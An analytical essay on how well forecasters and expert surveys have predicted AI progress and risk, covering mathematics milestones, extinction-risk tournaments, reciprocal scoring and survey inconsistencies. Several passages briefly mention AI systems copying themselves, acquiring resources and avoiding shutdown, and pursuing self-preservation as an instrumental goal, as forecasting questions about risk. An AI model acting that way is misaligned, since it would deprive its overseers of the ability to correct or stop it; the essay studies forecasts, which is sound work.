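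It was reasonable to doubt Hassabis, who had a commercial interest in the claim. He was right about the problem but wrong about who would solve it, and OpenAI's announcement came about two months after his window closed. Mayland treated the statement as the biggest factor in his forecast and suspected that some other panelists didn't know about it. If so, they could have found it with a few minutes of searching and then decided whether to dismiss it.

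Forecasters also had reasonable arguments for a low number. Panelists pointed out that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd likewise expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, though nobody could simply look up whether that gap was real. He also didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly.

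Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt may have had good reasons, but technology executives make many bold predictions, so one success does not show that the evidence supported his forecast. Some experts on the panel were also bound to look right later, because a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and a quarter gave 10% or less.

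I would not classify the panel's main forecasts as either bad judgment or unavoidable error. There is good evidence of avoidable mistakes about the rules and the Hassabis statement, but no good evidence that public facts justified a high chance of a solution by 2026.

#### The forecasters in summer 2026

The forecasters who gave 5% in the summer of 2026 had much more evidence. In May an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about distances between points on a plane, according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). Mathematicians had failed to settle the question for 80 years, so the result weakened the argument that AI could only handle problems with known answers, though it was still a long way from solving a Millennium problem.

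Only people inside OpenAI knew the most important facts. Daily Baltic reports that the company used a model the public could not try and ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Outsiders could not have known how good the model was or whether the company would pay for such an attempt.

Mathematicians may have had private information too. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* mentions that some mathematicians had accused OpenAI of trying to steal their thunder. If other groups were also close, the problem was nearer to a solution than most forecasters could tell.

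But even someone with inside knowledge probably could not have been certain of the outcome. The run took less than four days, so in June OpenAI itself may not have known that it would succeed. Its researchers could still have seen how the model did on easier open problems and given a much better estimate than 5%.

An information gap is therefore the best explanation for the summer miss, though confidence in it is moderate. The case would be stronger if someone at OpenAI had written down a higher estimate in June or July. The 5% may also have been partly bad judgment, since the forecasters knew about the Erdős result and years of surprises in the same direction.

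With the Riemann hypothesis solved, two companies' models had helped to solve two of the six remaining problems in less than eleven weeks. This suggests that the newest models were generally good at such problems, and that OpenAI's result in September was not just a lucky choice of problem. No forecast in the table was specifically about the Riemann hypothesis, so there is no separate miss to classify.

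A forecaster who said 5% in October would have had a much weaker excuse for such a miss than one who said it in June. It had been public knowledge since September 8 that AI could solve a Millennium problem, and later that month Palazzolo reported that OpenAI was close to solving another.

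## Forecasts of AI risk, where few questions resolve

Unlike forecasts of Olympiad gold and of the Millennium problems, which eventually resolved, most forecasts of an AI catastrophe won't resolve for decades, and nobody will be left to score them if humanity dies out.

### How little survival tells us

Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, according to Hadshar. If AI has done neither by 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.62% and the experts 97%, a ratio of about 1.03 to 1 in the superforecasters' favor. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would then be 50.7% sure of the lower one.

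More results of this kind add up slowly. Each non-occurrence multiplies the odds by 1.027, so the number needed for odds of 20 to 1 is

ln 20 / ln 1.027 ≈ 112

The 112 events would have to be independent and have the same two forecasts, and none of them could occur during its forecast period. The tournament's forecasts covered 78 years, so 112 such periods in a row would take more than 8,700 years. Asking the question every year doesn't shorten this, because the yearly ratios multiply to the same 1.027 over the 78 years.

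A single occurrence would favor the experts by 7.9 to 1, but nobody could use that result if the event was extinction. Smaller disasters are a little easier to learn from. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the forecasts for 2100 were 12% and 2.13%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 against the experts would take 28 non-occurrences, still far more than anyone will observe.

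The share of error that counts as avoidable also depends on the scoring rule. If the correct probability is 3%, a forecaster who says 0.38% makes an avoidable error of 0.0007 on the Brier score, about 2% of their expected total. On the logarithmic score, the avoidable error is 0.036, or 21% of the total. Tetlock therefore recommends logarithmic scoring for existential risks, but using it would not reduce the number of events needed to find out who had made the mistake.

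The superforecasters' record on world events doesn't settle the matter either. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournament behind that record used questions about events that experts thought were 10% to 90% likely. They expect the methods that improved those forecasts to help less as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly the benefit fades.

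Tetlock and colleagues were replying to Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme events, and his co-authors, who consider forecasting tournaments useless for rare disasters. Taleb's group argues that it may take centuries to learn who is well calibrated, so society should concentrate on preventing the most compelling dangers. Tetlock and colleagues answer that people need a rough probability to decide which dangers are compelling, and that without one, anybody with a frightening enough story could block any technology.

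### The extinction estimates

The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. (Hadshar's count of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the whole tournament must be the wrong way round, since 88 superforecasters answered these questions.)

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
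| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and eight times theirs for 2100. The often quoted figures of 6% and 1% from the same tournament are forecasts of extinction from any cause.

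Karger and colleagues suggest that the debate changed so few minds because people looked for evidence to confirm their views when no embarrassing result was likely to arrive soon. They support this by reporting that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is an error, but the difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who fears only AI far more advanced than today's should show the same pattern.

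The exact numbers are not very reliable. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, in a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of the risk of extinction by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. The institute's research director says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

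Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI risk therefore probably comes from different views of how fragile the world is, rather than from different knowledge of AI.

### Whether accurate forecasters worry more or less

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so these results give no reason to trust one side over the other.

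With 169 people, any correlation above about 0.15 would have been statistically significant, so a strong link between measured accuracy and beliefs about risk is unlikely. This makes it hard for either side to dismiss the other as bad forecasters.

Skill and beliefs could still be moderately correlated, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose skill accounts for 30% of the variance in the scores and luck for the rest. A true correlation of 0.25 between skill and beliefs would show up as about 0.14, which is too small to detect.

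The test also provides little evidence about AI in particular, because much of it concerns whether people who are good at forecasting things like the price of hydrogen worry more about AI. The experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology, so the climate questions could have hidden a link between accuracy on the AI questions and worry about AI.

A correlation based only on the AI questions would be hard to interpret too. The four AI results may largely reflect one surprise about the pace of progress, and people who expected fast progress were probably already more worried about AI risk. They would deserve credit for being right about the pace, but that wouldn't show they were right about what very capable AI would do.

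### Scoring people on each other's answers

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions that would take too long to resolve. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) split skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for accurately predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, each person's best prediction of that median is their own best estimate of the truth.

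In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast pandemic deaths over the next century, and win a prize if they all agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, and that careful work leads everyone to the same number, they can win only by doing that work too.

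The method did well in a randomized test over a few weeks. In early June 2021, 1,284 paid participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. Some competed for a prize for accuracy and others for a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, while a control group was only entered in a lottery. The median standardized error (lower is better) was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, based on each person's whole range of forecasts, matching the panel worked slightly worse than aiming for accuracy (p = 0.03).

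Predicting the panel's forecast is nearly the same task as predicting the outcome when a question looks only a few weeks ahead, because the participants and the panel can look up the same recent figures. They have much less to look up for questions about the year 2100.

In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

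Forecasters can also agree and be wrong, and Tetlock accepts that agreement is "no guarantee of truth". Under a rule that scores agreement, anyone who predicted that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold would have earned a perfect score, even though AI went on to reach gold-medal level.

The method can also discourage people from using private information. A forecaster who has seen an unreleased AI model would lose points by using that knowledge, unless the other group had it too. The *Reciprocal Scoring* paper suggests large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams may help when the fact is in an obscure article, but not when it is a company secret.

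### Searching for earlier questions

Another substitute for outcomes is to find near-term questions that would change people's minds about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups estimated how likely an existential catastrophe was, which included both extinction and a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years.

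Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these changes didn't all come from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

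Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with those arguments doesn't explain much of this gap. Unfamiliarity may matter more among AI experts in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation.

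One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The expected change is so small partly because the skeptics were almost sure that there would be no such finding. Rodriguez and Harris report that the skeptics gave one about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If their forecasts are consistent, the absence of such a finding should lower the estimate only to 0.091%.

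If both sides predict the same near-term results, those results also can't show who is right. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions. In the 2023 study, both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%). They also gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%.

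The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. If the worried group is right, the evidence should be obvious by the 2040s, but questions that resolve in 2030 may resolve before much of it appears.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's own risk levels

Some questions about AI risk do resolve within a year. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the levels of risk it assigned to its models by the end of 2025. The company rated each kind of danger as low, medium, high or critical. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts and the results:

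| Kind of risk | Increase | Forecast | Did it rise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer, because OpenAI dropped the category in April |

The average Brier score on the three questions that resolved was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. But the expected score would have been 0.226 even if the three probabilities had been exactly right, and three results are too few for the difference to show bad judgment.

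The respondents' reasoning about biological and chemical weapons is more informative. A model could earn a high rating by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by enabling someone with basic training to create a threat. Many respondents argued that new kinds of threat would be hard for AI to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted that AI would give people with little training enough help to earn that rating, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 did. Their doubt resembles the mistake in the virology forecast. But a rating doesn't directly measure danger, and AI didn't help the novices in the randomized laboratory trial.

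OpenAI also writes the definitions and decides when a model meets them. Some respondents expected it to avoid raising a level because that would invite scrutiny. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the forecasting error on biological and chemical weapons, because the same incentive applied to the other categories.

On the persuasion question, anyone who foresaw that OpenAI would drop the category got no credit, and nobody's forecast of the risk level received a score. If companies tended to drop categories when a high rating became likely, the questions that still resolved would make AI look safer than it was. One dropped category is not evidence that they do, but question writers can guard against this by asking separately whether the company will keep the category, and by naming an outside test to use if it doesn't.

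### What AI can do and what people will choose

A forecast of a company's rating depends on both what its AI will be able to do and what the company will decide. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will reach a dangerous level, and a 75% chance that the company will then raise its rating. Another gives 60% and 100%. Both forecast a 60% chance of a higher rating, so they will get the same score. But if the rating stays the same, the first forecaster should still think it 50% likely that the model has reached that level, while the second should be sure that it hasn't.

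Extinction forecasts also depend on both AI capabilities and how people respond to them. Participants in the 2022 tournament argued about how capable AI would become, whether people would give it control of critical systems, and whether regulation would work.

A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or to transform the world as profoundly. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates fell only from about nine to six, so most of the relative gap seems to come from disagreement about what happens after such AI arrives, including how people respond. The comparison is loose, because only 21 to 23 experts answered and the follow-up defined extinction slightly differently.

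Outsiders' uncertainty about existing AI is the easiest kind to reduce, through disclosure and independent testing. These would improve forecasts for 2050 much less, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

Companies and governments can reduce uncertainty about some of their own choices. For example, OpenAI could announce which test result will trigger a higher rating and promise to keep the category until the end of the year. Outsiders would then mainly have to forecast the test result. No such promise can bind the people in charge in 2070, and their choices may depend on the forecasts. A warning can lead people to take precautions that prevent the disaster, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

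Forecasts of risk with and without a policy can mislead about the policy's effect, even though forecasters don't have to estimate the chance that it is adopted. *Reciprocal Scoring* gives the example of mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives could therefore still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one. Likewise, if governments regulate AI strictly only after a serious accident, the forecast risk could be higher with strict regulation than without it.

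To separate a policy's effect from the politics, Tetlock proposes asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had chosen differently, so forecasters can be scored only on how well they predict each other.

Some questions about AI risk can resolve often enough to give forecasters a track record, such as whether an independent group will find a particular dangerous ability by a given date, and what the company will do within six months of the finding. Forecasters who do well on these will still have had little practice at judging how likely the ability is to cause a catastrophe.

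## What expert surveys reveal about themselves, and how to use them

Contradictory forecasts reveal forecaster error before anyone knows the outcome, so we can use them to test surveys about dates as distant as 2050.

The best material for this test comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. (The median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics comes from the December 2024 survey.) According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents received $50. About 15% took part.

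### Decades of difference from a change of wording

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimate when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Others estimate when there will be "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

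Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was much later in every survey with published dates for both. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by Alexander, gives the 2016 dates, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the 2023 dates.

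| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the table doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should have similar beliefs, so we can estimate how many people would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both. In 2023, the combined forecast for every task reached 50% in 2047. The forecast for every occupation reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, and a straight line between those points puts it at about 15% in 2047.

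That puts the average 35 percentage points in the wrong direction. Only inconsistent researchers can add to this gap, each by at most 100 points. So at least about 35% of researchers held contradictory views, if they read the questions as AI Impacts defined them. If the typical contradiction was 50 points, the share was at least 70%.

Respondents may not have read the questions that way. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organization RAND, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, although the definition only requires that someone could build the machines. The occupation question also came at the end of a list of specific jobs, which may have made people think of the hardest ones. Some of the gap may therefore reflect an unclear question rather than bad reasoning. But whatever date researchers believe is right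 for the event AI Impacts defined, at least one of the two survey dates, 2047 and 2116, is off by about 35 years or more.

Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2016, some researchers gave the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, and their median answer was 2020. Others gave the chance that AI would do it by 2026, and their median answer was 50%. Based on the first group's answers, that chance should have been well above 50%. According to RAND's review, such changes in the question shift forecasts of human-level AI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

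The surveys' best-known result looks more stable. In 2023 AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and asked everyone about extremely bad outcomes. The median probability was 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so the result doesn't depend on worried people being more willing to take part.

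Even these answers contradict each other. The 10% was for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI, while a catastrophe from AI advances of any kind got 5%, though the broader event can't be less likely. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the underlying difference may be small. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the survey's wording also covered outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, and AI Impacts doesn't know how much of the 5% is extinction.

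### Mistakes about the present

A forecaster can also be wrong about things that have already happened. The 2022 survey repeated the 2016 questions on 32 milestones, including some that AI had since reached. In 2019 a poker program had beaten a group that included a World Series of Poker champion, but the median researcher in 2022 expected AI to become good enough to win that tournament in 2027. Researchers also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2025, though it had already done so in 2021.

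The facts were public, so these errors were avoidable. Some respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a milestone AI had already passed, and taken the question to mean something harder. But Alexander found the same pattern on five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. Researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. Those five count as roughly one miss, since a single system reached them all. People outside OpenAI had not seen that system when the survey was taken.

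The 2016 respondents had looked far better. Of the milestones that could be judged by 2023, they dated six too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. Alexander suggests that they were partly lucky. Perhaps researchers in both years guessed around five to ten years because that sounded right for a medium-hard problem. That guess would have been about right in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022, when AI was months away from several of the milestones.

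The survey takes about 15 minutes, which leaves little time to look anything up. A researcher who works on robot arms may never have thought about when AI will write a bestseller. So the answers are probably closer to first impressions than to the forecasts of people who spent dozens of hours on the 2022 tournament.

### Dates that stay the same distance away

Even before these surveys, people suspected that forecasters choose dates a comfortable number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction, among experts and non-experts alike. The experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked much like the ones that had already failed. Platt's law, a similar observation, says that forecasters usually place human-level AI 30 years away.

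A forecast date can keep receding without any error in judgment. Suppose the chance of success is 2.3% every year. There is then an even chance of success within 30 years, and if nothing happens for a decade, there is still an even chance within the next 30. Someone who says "30 years" in 1990 and again in 2000 may therefore be consistent. The pattern becomes suspicious when plenty of new evidence has arrived in the meantime. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone in AI Impacts' surveys slipped by three years even though AI had advanced quickly, so researchers were probably reacting too little to the evidence.

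Forecast dates for human-level AI have since moved closer. In 2016, researchers estimated that machines able to do every task were 45 years away. The estimate fell to 38 years in 2022 and 24 years in 2023. Most of the change happened in a single year, just after ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, so some of the change could come from differences in who answered.

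In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Under the definition, AI must outperform 90% of professionals at nearly everything except physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median answer was 2050, later than the 2023 survey's 2047 for AI that can do every task, even though the panel's milestone seems easier and its members had seen more than two years of further progress. The later date doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the panel includes economists and policy specialists and its question also requires other panelists to agree.

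The 2050 figure is also easy to misread. It is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, assuming it happens before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance of that. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40%, and on the panel's figures it reaches 50% around 2057.

Forecasters who follow AI research closely have moved much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that makes human researchers unnecessary at an AI company to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with roughly 80% of the speedup due to AI. Panelists answering in the spring didn't have that estimate. Automating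 AI research is also narrower than automating nearly all office work, the event the panel forecast, so one can expect the first in 2027 and the second considerably later, though probably not decades later.

### What disagreement between experts measures

When experts give a whole range of possible outcomes, we can split the variation in their forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' central forecasts

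The average of the experts' own variances measures how unsure they are individually, and the variance of their central forecasts measures how much they disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that, across all questions that allowed ranges, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total and disagreement 51%. Experts disagreed widely on some questions. For example, a quarter of them thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter thought such drugs would bring in less than 10%.

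The 49% and 51% shares do not correspond to unavoidable and avoidable error, as a small example shows. Suppose two experts forecast the same benchmark score, one expecting 40% and the other 60%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance of their individual forecasts is 100. The variance from their disagreement is also 100, because each central forecast is 10 points from the midpoint.

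| Situation | Central forecasts | Each expert's standard deviation | Own uncertainty | Disagreement | Disagreement as share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 40 and 60 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both become more confident | 40 and 60 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 80% |
| They settle on the midpoint | 50 and 50 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Only the experts' opinions change from row to row. The benchmark and the AI systems stay the same, so the irreducible uncertainty is the same in all three. If the score turns out to be 90%, the two experts who agreed on 50% will both be badly wrong. Something similar may be happening with the 80% time horizon for 2026, on which the panel's experts and superforecasters nearly agreed.

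Disagreement shows avoidable error if the experts have the same information. RAND's review notes that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. AI Impacts points out that answers to its own surveys vary so widely that most respondents must be fairly inaccurate, although their average could still be good.

Choosing experts by profession doesn't seem to settle which forecasts to trust. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on the panel gave similar forecasts, and the differences between these groups were rarely significant. But *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that researchers at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies, based on 25 interviews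 in August and September 2025. The two results could both be right, because the interviews covered few people and a more extreme scenario, and the panel's "industry" group includes many people who don't work at those companies.

Asking the same question twice also reveals some noise. When the panel rated AI's importance by 2040 a second time, nine months later, 15% of the experts and superforecasters moved up by more than one level on the ten-level scale, and 11% moved down by more than one. The same public news was available to all of them. Some may have learned different things or found new arguments, but such large shifts in both directions suggest that many people's answers were not very firm to begin with.

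#### A percentage that was not a probability

Researchers can also introduce errors when they report a survey. The panelists read descriptions of a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI by 2030, and estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the closest to reality. On average, they expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match. It changed the wording after critics objected, including the blogger titotal, who explained the mistake in detail.

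The difference is like that between a candidate's share of the vote and their chance of winning. An expert who is sure that exactly 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario gives it no chance of being the most popular of the three. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. A third might think there is a 69% chance that it will win narrowly, with just over a third of the votes, and a 31% chance that it will get none. All three expect an average share of 23%, so the published number is compatible with any chance of winning from 0% to 69%.

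### Averaging, weighting and adding trends

Averaging the experts' answers is the simplest way to improve on individual ones. It would remove the 51% of variance that comes from disagreement and so cut the typical error by about 30% (the square root of 0.49 is 0.7), if the panel's experts judge their own uncertainty correctly and their average is unbiased. The gain will be smaller if they all expect too little progress.

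Different ways of averaging experts' forecasts can give very different results. Suppose five experts give an event chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 62%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyzes the 2023 answers, merging the task and occupation questions, and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual summary of the same survey gives a 50% chance by 2047 for every task. AI Impacts is very confident that reports should show the range of answers, moderately confident about merging the questions and not at all confident about preferring the median to the mean.

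Merging the two questions at least stops people from quoting whichever date suits them. The true date may still not fall between the two, since both could be too late.

Giving more weight to people with good records is harder for AI than for elections, because the outcomes of AI questions are linked and so provide little evidence about who is skilled. Metaculus weights its combined forecast by past accuracy. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, in which this forecast beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. The weighted forecast was therefore useful on AI too, but its advantage was only about 70% as large, which may just be because the AI questions were harder.

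Survey organizers could give more weight to people who answer consistently and know what AI can already do. They could check both on the day of the survey, without waiting decades to see whose forecasts were right. A researcher who predicts that AI will gain an ability in 2027 that it already has probably deserves less weight on forecasts for 2040. Nobody has shown that this weighting would improve long-range forecasts of AI, and removing contradictions from an AI forecaster's answers helped only a little.

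Another option is to average a survey with an extrapolated trend. If the two have unrelated errors of the same size, averaging halves the expected squared error. But on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench in 2025, the AI Digest survey and the fitted curve made similar errors, so their average was barely more accurate than the survey and slightly less accurate than the curve. Respondents also look at trends, so a survey and a curve may share a mistake.

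### Shifting forecasts to correct a past bias

If forecasters have underestimated progress in the past, it seems natural to raise their next forecasts. The 2022 tournament shows which way to adjust them but not by how much, because its organizers published the probability forecasters gave each result rather than how far off the forecasts were. As an illustration, suppose someone decided after that tournament to increase every predicted gain in AI by a third. The table applies this rule to the AI Digest survey, using the forecasts and results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

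| Measure | Median forecast | Corrected forecast | Result | Effect of the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.13 | Worse |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 80.9% | Worse |
| Cybench | 62% | 71% | 82% | Better |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72% | 72.6% | Better |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 45% | 40.7% | Worse |
| AI company revenue | $16 billion | $20 billion | $30.4 billion | Better |

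The correction improves three forecasts and worsens three. No increase of any size could have improved all six, because the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was already too high. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the root mean squared error falls from 12.3 points to 8.7, so a reader who cares mostly about avoiding large misses might accept the correction. But its benefit depends on two benchmarks in one year, and doubling the predicted gains instead would have raised the SWE-bench Verified forecast to 104%, which is impossible.

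The correction would also have made a forecast outside the table less accurate, by raising predicted public concern, which was already too high. One adjustment can't fix errors in both directions, and separate adjustments for benchmarks, revenue and public opinion would each be based on very few results.

Political science offers a more developed model. Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, regularly asks political scientists about threats to it. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) covers its 29th survey, of 568 experts in July 2026. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for six events alongside a "calibrated" one that corrects for their pessimism.

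Suppose that when experts gave bad events a 40% chance, the events happened 20% of the time. In odds, 40% is 2 to 3 and 20% is 1 to 4, so the experts' odds were too high by a factor of 2.7. Dividing the odds of a new 10% forecast by the same factor would correct it to 4%. Using odds keeps the result between 0% and 100%, unlike the rule of adding a third.

Bright Line Watch also has some practices that would be useful in AI surveys. It keeps the original forecast next to the corrected one, so readers can judge the adjustment. It lists forecasts from Metaculus and three AI systems for comparison. It also leaves resolved and canceled questions in the record, which makes readers less likely to remember only the striking misses.

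Estimating a correction for bias will be harder in AI surveys. Researchers who ask the same profession about many short-run events can check whether the profession's pessimism persists. AI forecasters get a few new results each year, many of which share a cause, and their bias may change once they hear about it. Todd, for example, has already adjusted his own forecasts, so a further correction based on his old record may overshoot.

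Forecasts by the leaders of AI companies seem to need correcting in the other direction. Todd looked back over 18 months of their statements and found that their six-month forecasts usually took six to 18 months to come true. This pattern still needs to be tested on new statements.

### What policymakers can use surveys for

AI Impacts argues that policymakers can't avoid guessing about the future. Whether a government regulates a technology carefully or rushes it, it is betting on what the benefits and harms will be. Where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. The surveys also disproved the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and it hardly matters there whether the right number is 5% or 2%.

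AI Impacts calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need closer study.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues more firmly against planning around a date. It recommends using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as defense planners do when they work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. The review also recommends asking experts how timelines would differ under different policies, because a forecast is of limited use to officials if it doesn't show what their own actions would change.

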